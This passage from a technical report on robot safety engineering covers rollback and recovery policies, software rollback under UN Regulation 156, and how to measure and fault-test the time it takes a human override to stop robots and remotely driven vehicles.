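If the analyser has already added a reagent to one of the vials, *B* is infinite because nothing can undo that step. A new measurement is still useful, since it may show that the warning was false. If it confirms an error that can't be corrected without undoing that step, the robot has to call a person.

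The graph also reduces how much the robot has to undo. Because it records which actions relied on which belief, a robot that misreads the label on vial 2 has to undo only the actions that relied on that label. If the robot had recorded only the order of its steps, it would have to undo everything it did after the misreading.

The simple comparison assumes that the doubtful beliefs are independent, that correcting one doesn't affect the cost of correcting another, and that one measurement settles the matter. A camera that misread a label because of glare may well misread it again. For suspected sensor errors, Liu and colleagues therefore favour a different kind of sensor where one is available, such as a scale. When the assumptions fail, their method updates the probabilities of all possible errors together and calculates the benefit of each measurement *m* as

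g(m) = V − (c + V′)

where *V* is the expected loss if the robot stops measuring and takes the best available decision, *c* is the cost of the measurement, and *V′* is the expected loss after it, averaged over its possible results. The robot makes the measurement with the largest positive benefit, then calculates again. Because it looks only one measurement ahead, it can miss a series of measurements that would pay off together but not singly.

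In simulated pouring tasks, the method's losses were about a fifth lower than those from restarting the whole task, but it wasn't significantly better than an older troubleshooting method that also chooses between observing and repairing. The results therefore support measuring before undoing more strongly than they support this particular algorithm. An engineer can apply the rule with a short table of losses, but has to estimate *q* from records of past warnings. The robot will undo sound work if the estimate is much too high and ignore real errors if it is much too low.

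### Learned recovery and reset policies

Engineers can't write a rollback for every way a vial might jam or tip, but they can train a policy to handle failures. A recovery policy is trained to reach any state from which the task can continue, while a reset policy is trained to return to the starting state. In their survey *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that models which turn images and instructions into movements can't consistently recover from failures by themselves, so another part of the system has to organise the recovery.

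*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, describes such a system. In one example, a coffee-making robot has to hang a filter in a cup. If one edge of the filter's support ring slips below the rim, pushing down further may wedge the ring or move the cup. The system pauses the remaining movements and reviews everything since the last state it had verified. A vision-language model calls other programs to locate the cup and filter and assess the contact between them. If something hides the rim, the system looks again, within a fixed limit, before it decides. It then writes a correction, such as lifting the ring, aligning it and lowering it again. A small trained network changes the policy's movements to match this correction, and the system checks the result before it returns to the task.

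The review distinguishes "no" from "unknown", which a simpler retry would not. In tests on a real robot, a lighter version of the correction network raised the completion rate after failures from 14% to 94% at one filter-handling step and from 8% to 82% at another. Coffee filters are cheap, but a policy that learns from failed attempts will break many glass vials if it trains on real ones.

In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues described a reset policy that trains alongside the main policy and learns to estimate its chance of getting back to the start. The system checks this estimate before the main policy takes an action. If the estimate is too low, the system drops the action and the reset policy takes over. The vial robot would then turn back before pushing a vial too close to the edge of the bench to retrieve. The approach needs no list of irreversible actions, but the estimate is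 only reliable in situations similar to those in training and may be too high in unfamiliar ones.

The rule for switching to the recovery policy and back is at least as important as the policies themselves. As in a Simplex system, it has to switch while the recovery policy can still succeed, and it needs a stricter threshold for switching back. The trigger should also include measurements such as force, weight or elapsed time, because a policy that misjudges the scene may also misjudge its own chance of success.

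The rule must also limit the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one gripper in five has a loose finger pad, and that a grasp succeeds nine times in ten with a sound gripper but never with a loose pad. After one failure, the probability of a loose pad is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. After two it is 96%, so a third attempt would succeed only about 3% of the time, and each attempt risks breaking the vial. One retry is reasonable here, and after that the robot should call someone. A human stop must end a recovery attempt as readily as it ends any other movement.

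### Rolling back software and models

Software is the only part of the robot that an engineer can restore almost exactly to an earlier state. A common method is to store two complete versions. While version 1 runs, the robot writes version 2 to a separate part of its memory, then restarts with version 2 on trial. If version 2 doesn't pass its health checks within a set time, a small startup program switches back to version 1. A power cut during installation does no harm because version 1 is still intact.

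The health checks must test more than whether the program starts. The vial robot could check that its scanner and cameras respond, that the stop button reaches the drives, and that it brakes within the expected distance while carrying a tray of water-filled plastic vials. A learned model needs further checks, since it can load without errors and still drive worse than the old one. The maker can run the new model on recorded journeys and compare its choices with the old model's. The maker can also run the new model on the robot without giving it control of the motors.

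An engineer who restores an old model has to restore everything that belongs with it, including the camera calibration, speed limits and skill declarations. An old model with a new calibration may reach 2 cm to one side of every vial. The old software also has to be able to read the stored data. If version 2 has converted the sample records to a new format, version 1 may start but fail to find any vials. It is safest for version 2 to keep writing the old format until nobody expects to go back to version 1.

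Rare faults may take many hours of operation to appear, so the maker should release an update to a few robots first. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs at random about once in 500 hours of operation. Two robots running for a day have only a 9% chance of revealing it, while twenty robots running for three days accumulate 1,440 hours and have a 94% chance. The smaller trial would still catch an update that fails immediately.

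Rollback conflicts with a common security measure. An attacker who can't forge the maker's signature may install an old signed version with a known security hole. To prevent this, many devices keep a counter in protected memory and refuse any version with a lower number. The same counter would stop the robot from returning to version 1 after version 2 fails.

One solution is to raise the counter only after version 2 has passed its checks and a trial period, so that the old version can still be installed until then. Another is to use a separate security number that rises only when an update fixes a serious vulnerability, so that most rollbacks remain possible. When the maker must block the old version, it can add the security fix to that version and release the result as version 3. Until version 3 is ready, the robot needs a small fallback program that can keep it still, report its state and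 accept an update, but can't drive it. This takes the robot out of service, which is usually better than running software that an attacker can control.

The robot should change software versions only at its charging point and with an empty tray, and a person should repeat the stop tests after each change. The tests are needed after a rollback too, because the old version may be running with new drives, a new network or a different payload.

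### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Since January 2021, UN Regulation 156 has set binding rules on this subject for cars, lorries, buses, trailers and agricultural vehicles whose software the manufacturer can update, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish version in the European Union's Official Journal. (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, and only its original texts are legally binding.) The European Union has added the regulation to its requirements for approving whole vehicles. It doesn't apply to the vial robot, but it is a useful model.

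Under the English text on the website Glama, the manufacturer must ensure that after a failed or interrupted wireless update, the vehicle can either restore its systems to their previous version or enter a safe state. An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to complete it and, if necessary, to return to the previous version or reach the safe state. If the vial robot needs 50 Wh to install an update and 25 Wh to restore the old version (illustrative figures), it should not start the update with less than 75 Wh in its battery.

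If updating could be unsafe while the vehicle is moving, the manufacturer must show how it prevents anyone from driving during the update. It must also keep the driver from using any function that would affect safety or the update. An update that needs skilled work to finish, such as recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update changes and how long it should take, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

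Because the regulation allows either outcome, it doesn't guarantee a working car. UNECE defines the safe state as a mode of operation, after something has failed, without an excessive level of risk. On a plain reading, a parked car that won't start could meet that definition, although its owner might be stranded. The flexibility is still sensible, because a component with room for only one version may be unable to return to the previous one if an update fails halfway.

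The rule also covers only updates that fail or stop partway, not an update that installs correctly and then makes the car brake late. To address that risk, the regulation requires the manufacturer to have procedures for checking that the update suits each target vehicle and confirming that it passed its tests before release. The manufacturer must also record the hardware and software configuration of the approved systems before and after each update. Without that record, an engineer rolling back an update can't be sure which configuration to restore.

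GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports that the UN's vehicle forum has since adopted a first series of amendments to the regulation. The proposal concerned the identification numbers for approved software, so the duties after a failed update probably remain the same. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists ISO 24089 as the closest standard for the engineering details. A maker of vial robots could adopt the regulation's rules on power, parking and records almost unchanged. It should also add a requirement to measure the stop again after every update or rollback, since either can change how quickly the robot responds.

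## Measuring how quickly an override works

Once the vial robot has its time limit, exit plans and override path, someone has to show that the finished machine stops in time. Pressing the red button ten times in an empty corridor and timing the stops with a stopwatch wouldn't show much. Hand timing can easily be off by 0.1 s, about three times the 0.035 s in which the wired circuit should respond. The ten presses would also test only one speed and one load, with everyone expecting the stop.

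### From the press to standstill

The tester begins by deciding which events start and end each interval, and how to detect them.

| Event | How to detect it | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard appears | A lamp lights up when a dummy enters the camera's view | Start of the human time |
| Press | A small extra switch on the button | Start of the response time |
| First effect | A sensor on the motor cables shows the current changing | End of the response time, start of the stopping time |
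| Standstill | An outside camera shows no movement of chassis, arm or tray for 0.5 s | End of the stopping time |

The robot's own log is a poor substitute for these sensors. On the wireless path, an entry such as "stop received" appears only after a delay of about 0.1 s in the console and the network. A wheel sensor can also register standstill while the robot is still sliding on locked wheels. NIST used data from an independent measurement system to analyse the performance of a system that stops a robot near people, and the maker of the vial robot should do the same.

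The tester should also record the power to the drives, because video doesn't show which stop category the robot used. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid that apparently keeps its power on to stop and stay stopped. That rules out category 0 and looks more like category 1. The paper leaves the classification open, since it depends on how the robot stops internally and on when, if ever, the power goes off.

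All the signals should go to one recorder so that they share a clock. If the supervisor's console is in another building, the tester needs two recorders, and their clocks can easily drift apart by 0.07 s in an hour. The tester can measure the difference between the clocks by feeding the same signal to both recorders before the test and again after it. An error of 0.03 s hardly matters when measuring a supervisor's reaction time, but it is almost as long as the response time of the red button's circuit.

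### Speeds, loads and poses under ISO 10218

ISO 10218 sets the test conditions for robot arms. The first part of the current edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has an annex on measuring stopping time and distance that anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the new edition became a harmonised standard under the EU's outgoing Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.

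Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* shows how one maker applied the 2011 edition. Doosan measures the base, shoulder and elbow joints, which travel furthest. For category 1 stops, it tests the base and shoulder at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and arm extension. Testing every combination would take 27 set-ups per joint. It tests the elbow at a fixed extension, and category 0 stops only at the maximum values. The shoulder and elbow must stop while moving downward, when gravity works against the brakes. In the 2025 edition, ISO also lists limiting stopping time and limiting stopping distance among a robot's safety functions.

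A robot arm can move surprisingly far after a stop begins. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) gives stopping figures for the IRB 760, a heavy arm with a reach of 3.2 m, at full speed, load and extension. In a category 0 stop, the base joint turns another 32.9 degrees in 0.75 s, which moves the end of the fully extended arm about 1.8 m. In a category 1 stop, the joint turns 54.3 degrees in 1.19 s and the end of the arm moves about 3.0 m, far enough to hit someone standing 2.5 m along its path.

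Published figures like these are useful for planning a layout, but they can't replace a test on site. They come from moving one joint at a time, and *Robot stopping distances and times*, part of the specification for ABB's CRB 1300, warns that moving several joints together can lengthen the stop. Two arms of the same model can also differ, since category 0 distances depend on each arm's brakes and joint friction, as *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1* notes. Epson's *Appendix B* adds that the results depend on the robot's parameter settings. ABB's *Measuring Stopping Distance And Time* (2023) tells customers to test the robot with its real load, speed and tools, in its real surroundings, before production starts. ABB's software logs the stop signal and the joint position together on the same clock.

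A tester could use the same three steps for the vial robot, running it at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, with the tray a third full, two-thirds full and full, and with the arm extended by three different amounts. Ten stops for each of the 27 combinations make 270 stops, which would take about nine hours at two minutes each. The tester should also try an empty tray, a wet floor and a full battery. The full battery matters because some drives brake by charging the battery and brake less well when it is full.

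### The Lincoln procedure for farm robots

ARRNet's *Safety* (September 2025), hosted by the University of Lincoln, describes a test for mobile robots. ARRNet is a British network concerned with the regulation of farm robots. In the test, a small or medium-sized robot drives itself down a straight path 10–20 m long, on firm, dry ground, typically at 0.5–1.0 m/s. Each run has one obstacle, which may be a human dummy, a trolley or a cardboard box. Moving obstacles enter the path 5 s before the robot would reach them.

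The testers measure the time from detection to the start of the stop, the total stopping time, and the gap left between the robot and the obstacle. They repeat each trial at least five times. To pass, the robot must never hit anything, and it must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, act within 0.5 s of detection, leave a gap of at least 300 mm, and stop within 50 mm of the calculated point.

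Using dummies is sensible, and the remaining gap is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on which event starts the clock. The reaction time is less informative because it is measured from detection, so a robot that detects the dummy late can still record a fast reaction. Five repeats are also too few to support a detection rate of 95%, since a robot that detects only 80% of obstacles has a 33% chance of detecting five in a row. The 0.5 s limit wouldn't suit the vial robot, which would travel 0.75 m in that time.

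ARRNet's procedure tests only how the robot responds to obstacles, so nobody presses a button. To test a human command, the maker of the vial robot would have to add several trials:

- A tester presses the button while the path is clear. With an obstacle ahead, the robot might have stopped by itself.
- The tester repeats this with the red button and with the supervisor's console, in every operating mode, and starts the clock at the press.
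- After each stop, the tester checks that the robot stays still until someone resets it and gives a separate start command.
- A dummy crosses the path just as the tester presses the button. When the dummy has gone, the automatic stop may end, but the human one must hold.

### Delay on a remotely driven car

In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Sõiduki kaugjuhtimise viivituse mõõtmine*, Mäe (2025) measured the video and command delays on a Lexus test car that an operator drove remotely from a console made by Clevon.

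To measure the video delay, Mäe taped a small lamp inside a dark dome over one of the car's cameras. A cheap computer switched the lamp on or off about once a second and recorded the time of each switch. In the control room, a light sensor faced the spot on the screen where the lamp appeared, and another computer recorded when the spot changed. Both computers set their clocks from a time server. As a check, Mäe ran the lamp and the sensor side by side with no video link between them. The measured delay was 20 ms when one computer ran both and 48 ms when two computers did, so the clocks contributed an error of about 30 ms.

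Over 428 measurements, the video delay averaged 149 ms and ranged from 44 to 1,355 ms. These figures cover only changes from dark to light. Mäe left out changes from light to dark, which took much longer, perhaps because the sensor, the lamp or the screen was slow to go dark.

Mäe measured the delay in commands by comparing the positions of the pedal and steering wheel at the console with the positions that the car's brake and steering systems reported. Braking lagged by 96 ms on average and steering by 294 ms. The steering was slower partly because the team had limited its turning speed so that a safety driver in the car could intervene. Different ways of matching the two recordings gave average braking delays from 23 to 176 ms for the same drive. Testing a stop button avoids most of this uncertainty, since a press happens at one clear moment. Mäe measured braking only until the brake reached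 its position, so the figure doesn't include the time the car needs to slow down on snow.

Mäe added the average video and steering delays to an assumed human reaction time of 300 ms and got a total of about 750 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels more than 10 m in that time, and Mäe concluded that the system was too slow for city traffic. With the longest video delay instead of the average, the car would travel 27 m.

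For safety, the team used remote control only on a closed practice ground, with the safety driver on board. On the public roads to and from the ground, that driver drove normally while the equipment timed the video.

### Why a low average can hide long delays

Links with similar average delays can have very different maximum delays. In the Tartu measurements, video delay averaged 144 ms on the practice ground and 145 ms on the road, but the longest delay was 221 ms on the practice ground and 1,355 ms on the road. Delays for the omitted light-to-dark changes reached 994 ms on the practice ground, so the link there may have been less steady than the 221 ms maximum suggests.

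A common way to estimate the worst-case delay is to add three standard deviations to the average. For all the dark-to-light measurements together, that gives 149 + 3 × 78 = 383 ms, less than a third of the longest delay measured. The method works when the variation comes from many small, independent causes, but a long network delay usually has a single large cause, such as a lost connection, and can be many times the normal delay. At 1.5 m/s, the vial robot would travel 0.22 m during the average delay and 2.0 m during the longest.

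The measuring equipment can also hide long delays. Mäe's program matched each brightening of the screen with the last time the lamp had come on, usually within the previous 2 s, so it would have recorded a delay of 2.1 s as 0.1 s. Mäe noticed that the lamp sometimes changed more than once before the screen did, and recommends leaving more than 3 s between changes. Numbering each flash or command would remove the ambiguity.

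A test report should give the number of trials, the median, the 99th percentile, the longest time and a chart of all the times. Trials in which the machine never stops have no time to include in the average, so the report has to count them separately.

### Withdrawing permission at random moments

Testers tend to press the override button at convenient moments, such as when the robot is driving straight or waiting between two steps. Gill-Lakhowal instead recommends withdrawing the machine's authorisation at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit plan.

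Before each run of the vial robot, a program could pick a random moment for the override, without revealing it to anyone. An observer then uses a video of the run to check that the robot stayed within every limit in the exit plan, such as 0.3 m/s with a full tray, and started no new step after the override. On some runs, the tester should also press the red button during the exit to check that the emergency stop still works.

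Tsipursky proposes a similar drill for software agents in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives an agent several harmless tasks, withdraws permission halfway, and then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks have stopped. A green light on a dashboard isn't enough evidence that they have. The vial robot also delegates work. If it has already sent the analyser a command to start a measurement, the analyser can use up a sample even after the robot has stopped moving.

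Suppose a delivery takes 60 s, and a software fault makes the arm drop the tray if permission ends during the half second in which the gripper opens. A tester who always withdraws permission in the aisle will never find this fault. A tester who picks moments at random will hit it once in 120 runs on average, so 100 runs would miss it 43% of the time and 300 runs 8% of the time. Dividing the runs among the phases and picking a random moment within each is more efficient. If setting the tray down takes 5 s and gets 60 of the runs, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 0.2%. But the overall failure rate from such a test no longer reflects normal use, so the tester has to weight each phase's failure rate by how often overrides normally happen in that phase.

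Pressing the button at random times also makes the measured delays more accurate. The console sends a message every 50 ms, so a test program that always presses just before the next message would record delays up to 50 ms too short. If a redirection has to wait for a policy to finish its block of actions, the error could be as much as a second.

### Tests with people

The tests so far measure only the machine's response time. Measuring the human's response time requires participants who don't know when the hazard will appear. They should be the supervisors who will do the job, watching the usual number of robots and answering the usual messages. Each supervisor's first surprise is the most informative, because afterwards they will expect another.

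The tester should record three results: how long each supervisor takes, how many miss the hazard, and how many press when nothing is wrong. Suppose 18 of 20 supervisors press after 1.1 s on average and two never press. Reporting only the average would leave out the two misses, which are the most important result, so it is better to report how many pressed within the limit. Pressing the wrong control, such as pause instead of stop, counts as a miss if the robot then does the wrong thing. If the maker tells supervisors to stop the robot whenever they are in doubt, they will miss fewer hazards but shake more trays with unnecessary stops.

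Bystanders need a separate test because they may not know how to stop the machine. When a robot arm crushed the maintenance worker Kenji Urada at a Japanese plant in 1981, his colleagues didn't know that opening the safety fence would switch it off, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). They could only watch until someone cut the power. A test by the engineers who built the stop would not have revealed that problem. The maker of the vial robot could ask cleaners, nurses and visitors who have never used the robot to stop it, and time how long they take to find the button.

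A surprise trial must not put anyone in real danger. The hazard can be a soft dummy in a closed aisle, or a recorded scene on the supervisor's screen while the real robot stands still. Supervisors should agree beforehand to a period in which trials may happen, without knowing the dates of the trials. That probably makes them a little more alert, so the measured times will be slightly too short. They should be free to withdraw, and someone should explain each trial to them straight afterwards. Their employer shouldn't use the results to discipline them. The test leader needs to cancel a trial if the supervisor is already dealing with a real problem.

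### How many trials are enough

Suppose every press works. If each press fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* presses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
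| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation 3/*n* is good for about 30 trials or more. A robot that fails once in a hundred presses has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300. If the tester counts every late stop as a failure, the same 300 trials also show that at least 99% of stops meet the time limit.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The tester then has to find the cause, repair it and start again. Repeating the test until the robot passes proves little, because a robot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Even a good robot that fails only once in a thousand presses would fail this test about a quarter of the time.

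The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand presses on one afternoon beside one access point all test nearly the same situation, so the tester should spread them over several robots, the whole route, and the busiest hours. Repeated trials with one supervisor aren't independent either, and few makers can run a surprise test on 300 different supervisors, so tests with people give much weaker bounds.

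Testing alone can't establish the performance levels of ISO 13849-1. Level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing, a maker would need about three million hours without such a failure, or 340 years on one robot. The designer therefore has to rely on analysis of the circuit, and the timing tests check that the circuit works as the analysis assumes.

### A pass criterion for the vial robot

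A criterion for the robot could look like this. All the limits are illustrative, and the tray carries plastic vials of water.

| Test | Trials | The robot passes if, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Red button at 1.5 m/s, full tray | 300 | The drives respond within 0.05 s, the robot stops within 0.40 m, and no vial leaves the tray |
| Supervisor's stop at 1.5 m/s, full tray, random places and times | 300 | The drives respond within 0.3 s, the robot stops within 1.05 m, and nothing spills |
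| Permission withdrawn at random moments | 300, divided among the five phases | The robot follows the exit plan and starts no new step |
| Surprise: an open drawer comes into view 5 m ahead | 30 supervisors, once each | The supervisor presses stop within 2.6 s |

The first three tests use a robot without faults, so fault injection is also needed. The 2.6 s in the last row is the travel time left in the 5 m after subtracting the distance covered during the response time and gentle braking. Even if all 30 supervisors pass, one in ten supervisors in general could still miss the drawer. If that is too many, the robot needs a sensor at tray height.

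The limit for the supervisor's stop is 0.3 s because an occasional lost message will push the response past the 0.2 s allowed in the time budget. If the test accepts 0.3 s, the distance formula must use 0.3 s too, which raises the distance the robot needs for a standing pedestrian from 2.36 m to 2.51 m.

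## Testing overrides under realistic faults

People usually press a stop button because the robot is behaving oddly, and the fault behind the odd behaviour may also slow or block the stop. Suppose the vial robot's main computer is overloaded 1% of the time, but half of all stop commands come during those periods. If the stop fails once in 10,000 presses normally and once in 10 during an overload (illustrative figures), a tester who presses the button at random moments will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, but the rate in real use will be about 5%. The tester therefore has to cause the overload deliberately, which engineers call fault injection, and press the button while it lasts.

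### Building the fault list

The list of faults to test starts with a hazard analysis of the override path. For each component, the engineer asks what would happen if its output stopped, came late, were wrong, or froze at its last value. The supervisor will notice a black screen if a camera sends nothing, but a frozen image can make an aisle still look clear. A single fault can have many effects. For a farm robot, the European research project VALU3S analysed ten consequences of failing to detect that the remote controller had disconnected.

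Field incidents reveal faults that a desk analysis may miss. The humanoid in Beijing lost its link and thrashed on its back, so the fault list for a legged robot should include losing the link while lying down. The San Francisco power failure adds an event that triggers help requests from many machines at once. The engineer should also read the maintenance records and near-miss reports from the robot's own sites, because ramps, dust and long shifts wear out brakes and batteries at different rates.

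Each fault entry needs a location, size, onset, duration and expected response so that others can repeat the test. An entry such as "bad network" is too vague. FailBench, the test system in *Failing Gracefully* (2026), similarly classifies faults in simulated robots by whether they affect actuators, sensors or grippers, and by whether they appear instantly or develop gradually. The following list for the vial robot uses illustrative values.

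| Fault | Place | Size | Onset and duration | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Main computer | Every processor core busy | Sudden; 10 s | Both stops work as usual |
| Frozen picture | Supervisor's video | Same image repeated | Sudden; until restart | Robot brakes gently once the picture is 0.5 s old |
| Dirty window | Scanner | Range falls from 5 m to 1 m | Gradual, over a week; until cleaned | Robot slows down as the range shrinks |
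| Late messages | Radio link | Every message 0.5 s late | Over 10 s; lasts a minute | Robot rejects the messages and brakes |
| Worn linings | Wheel brakes | Half the normal force | Over months; until replaced | A regular brake test takes the robot out of service |
| Low battery | Power supply | Voltage dips when the arm lifts | Sudden; 0.2 s, repeatedly | A stop still works and holds through any restart |
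| Welded contact | Safety relay | One of two contacts stays closed | Sudden; until replaced | The other contact stops the robot, and the relay refuses the next reset |

A weak link needs separate tests for silence and delay, because they affect the robot differently. If the link goes silent, the watchdog stops the robot after 0.3 s. If every message arrives 1 s late, messages still come in every 50 ms, so a watchdog that checks only for arrivals never triggers. The supervisor's stop command then takes effect 1 s late, after the robot has travelled another 1.5 m. Unplugging the access point tests only for silence, so it would not reveal this problem.

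The engineer should write down the expected response before the test, because afterwards it is easy to call any reaction reasonable. For some faults, such as a single lost message, the right response is to continue operating.

### Simulation, test bench or live machine

A tester can inject faults into a complete simulation, into real controllers connected to a simulated world, or into the finished robot.

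| | Simulation | Real controllers, simulated world | Live machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | How the planner and the exit plans respond to thousands of faults | Whether the actual computers, relays and drives respond in time | Braking, spills, and radio coverage in the real building |
| What it can miss | Anything the model leaves out | Tyre grip, moving liquid, worn parts | Rare combinations, and faults too dangerous to inject |
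| Main cost | Building a good model | Building the test bench | Staff, a closed aisle and broken parts |
| Main risk | False confidence | A damaged controller or drive | A robot that doesn't stop |

Once the model exists, tests are faster to run in simulation than in the real world. VALU3S estimated that a test of a remotely driven vehicle takes 96 minutes in the real world and 30 minutes or less in simulation. The real-world figure is an eight-hour day divided by what works out as five tests. But the parts that VALU3S lists (three hours of preparation, two of testing and one of closing down) add up to only six hours, or 72 minutes per test. Preparation and closing down take four of those six hours, so the average time per test falls if the team runs more tests on the same day.

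A simulated fault has to resemble the real one. FailBench changes the simulated motors, joints and sensors instead of only adding noise to the commands, which should make its faults more realistic. Its "complete shutdown" removes all control from chosen joints and can represent either a failed motor driver or an emergency stop. It would be the wrong way to simulate an emergency stop on the vial robot, whose arm brakes under control. The simulated arm would go limp and drop a tray that the real arm would hold.

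A test bench runs the real computers at their real speed. VALU3S connected a mock-up of its remote-driving system, including the remote station and the car's control unit, to a simulated radio network. Another of its tools, NetLoiter, sits between two computers and delays, drops or reorders the messages between them. It can also search for the worst network conditions under which the system still works. This is often more informative than testing at one fixed delay, because it shows how much margin is left.

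Testers can inject some faults into a live machine simply by unplugging a cable. In *SPINE* (2026), a debugging study on real robot arms, researchers unplugged network and camera cables, and in one case left an emergency stop latched. Eleven of the twelve scenarios combined two faults, partly to see whether participants would stop looking after fixing the first. A technician restarting the vial robot after a stop could make the same mistake by reconnecting a loose cable and missing the broken camera next to it.

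Live tests are dangerous because the injected fault may disable the stop. The tester needs a closed aisle, a soft barrier, plastic vials and a low starting speed. The robot also needs a second way to stop that shares as little as possible with the path under test, such as a separate receiver that cuts the power and lets the spring brakes close. Before staff use the robot again, the tester has to remove any software that can delay a stop command.

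It makes sense to run every fault in simulation, repeat the timing-dependent ones on the bench, and use the live machine only for faults that involve braking, the load or the building.

### The VALU3S teleoperation tests

One of the clearest public sets of fault tests for remote driving comes from VALU3S and dates from 2023 or earlier. Its *UC2_R_1* sets delay limits for a 1,890 kg tow truck with a top speed of 5 km/h. Video may arrive up to 200 ms late and driving commands up to 50 ms late. At top speed, the truck travels 0.28 m in 200 ms and 0.07 m in 50 ms. *UC2_Eval_SCP_1* adds further tests.

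| Injected condition | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Video delay up to 200 ms and command delay up to 50 ms | The operator drives normally |
| Video delay far above 200 ms (such as 500 ms) and command delay above 50 ms (such as 200 ms) | The picture is distorted and late; the vehicle makes a safety stop |
| Command delay below 150 ms | The operator can still drive |
| Command delay of 150 ms | The vehicle makes a safety stop |
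| No heartbeat signal for over 500 ms, no commands and no video | The connection closes, and the operator sees a loading screen |
| Heartbeat and commands, but no video | The connection stays open |

The set includes conditions under which the vehicle should keep going, and it tests the command delay on both sides of the 150 ms threshold. The vial robot's maker could copy both strengths.

It also has weaknesses. The test with late video also delays the commands by 200 ms, which should trigger a stop by itself, so the vehicle would pass even if nothing in it monitored the video. A better test would delay only the video, by 500 ms. The expected results also give no time limit for the stop, and for a lost heartbeat they describe the operator's screen but not what the truck does.

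Keeping the connection open without video is sensible if the operator can then only stop the truck, but dangerous if they can still drive it. The expected result doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

VALU3S's online summaries give no measured outcomes for these tests. VALU3S's *UC2_Eval_VV_8* reports, without figures, that simulation greatly reduced the time and effort of testing, and its *UC2_Eval_VV_2* that simulation significantly raised the share of requirements that the team checked systematically. VALU3S's *UC2_Eval_SCP_5* describes the harm that jamming could do to the vehicle and its surroundings, but doesn't quantify it. The project's final evaluation, Kanak's (2023) *Evaluation report including the evaluation of the improved V&V processes*, has a section of quantitative results on car teleoperation.

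The limits don't transfer to other vehicles. In *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Network Disturbances for Remote Driving*, Trivedi and Warg (2023) injected network faults while people drove a simulated car. In their set-up, a 50 ms delay and 5% packet loss resulted in crashes, although 50 ms is within the VALU3S limit for commands to a slow truck.

An injected delay adds to the delay the system already has. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured the time from camera to screen in a driving simulator with 25 participants. It was about 413 ms with no added delay, and roughly 500 to 700 ms with 100 or 300 ms added. The VALU3S limit applies to the transmission between vehicle and station, so a link could meet it while the operator watched a picture more than half a second old. If the vial robot's video had the same 413 ms baseline, injecting another 200 ms would let the robot travel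 0.92 m before the supervisor saw a change, rather than the 0.30 m calculated from the injected delay alone. The tester should report the total delay as well as the added one.

### Recent fault-injection experiments

The largest of the recent experiments took place entirely in simulation. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two learned policies on a two-armed robot that performed six tasks, such as handing over a block and opening a microwave oven. They injected eight kinds of fault, including hiding an object from the camera, swapping roles in an instruction, changing an object's friction, delaying one arm, and letting go too early during a handover. They did 200 runs for each kind, or 1,600 in all. Every run had a control run, in which the injection changed nothing, and an exact repeat.

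The robot violated at least one safety requirement in 699 runs (44%). In 531 runs it encountered the intended hazard without a violation, and in the other 370 it failed the task without a violation. The controls produced no false alarms, and every repeated run matched its original.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether each run exposed the policy to the intended hazard. The injected change took effect in all 1,600 runs, but the policy met the hazard in only 1,230 of them, including just 103 of the 200 runs with faults in the gripper command. A test of the vial robot could easily miss its hazard too, for example if the tester delayed the supervisor's messages while the robot was parked. The record of each run should therefore show that the fault was active, that the robot was moving, and that someone used the override during the fault.

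In a separate comparison, 182 of 515 valid tests ended in a safety violation, and in 82 of those the robot still completed its task. Testers who checked only for task completion would have missed those 82, or 45% of the violations.

*EAST*'s systematic method of choosing faults covered all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault in each of five rounds, while random selection covered 59 to 63. But the random tests revealed 39 distinct patterns of failure, compared with 27 for the systematic tests. Testers should probably work through the fault list first, then use some of the remaining time for random tests.

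The experiment tested how policies behave under faults, not whether a person could stop them. It also expressed delays as a number of calls to the policy rather than in milliseconds, so they can't be used to set a time limit for overrides.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* tested a stop on a real walking robot by breaking the link to it in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the access point's antenna, unplugging its wired connection, and stopping the safety controller. In three trials of each method, the robot always came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s and never fell. Breaking the link at several points is good practice because a receiver may detect a dead access point but not a controller that has stopped.

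Twelve successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The robot also worked in a 3 m by 1.5 m area with one access point, so the test did not cover switching between access points. The team planned 20 to 30 runs of each scenario, including emergency stops while the robot walks and while it handles objects, but left results on reliability and stopping distance to a later study.

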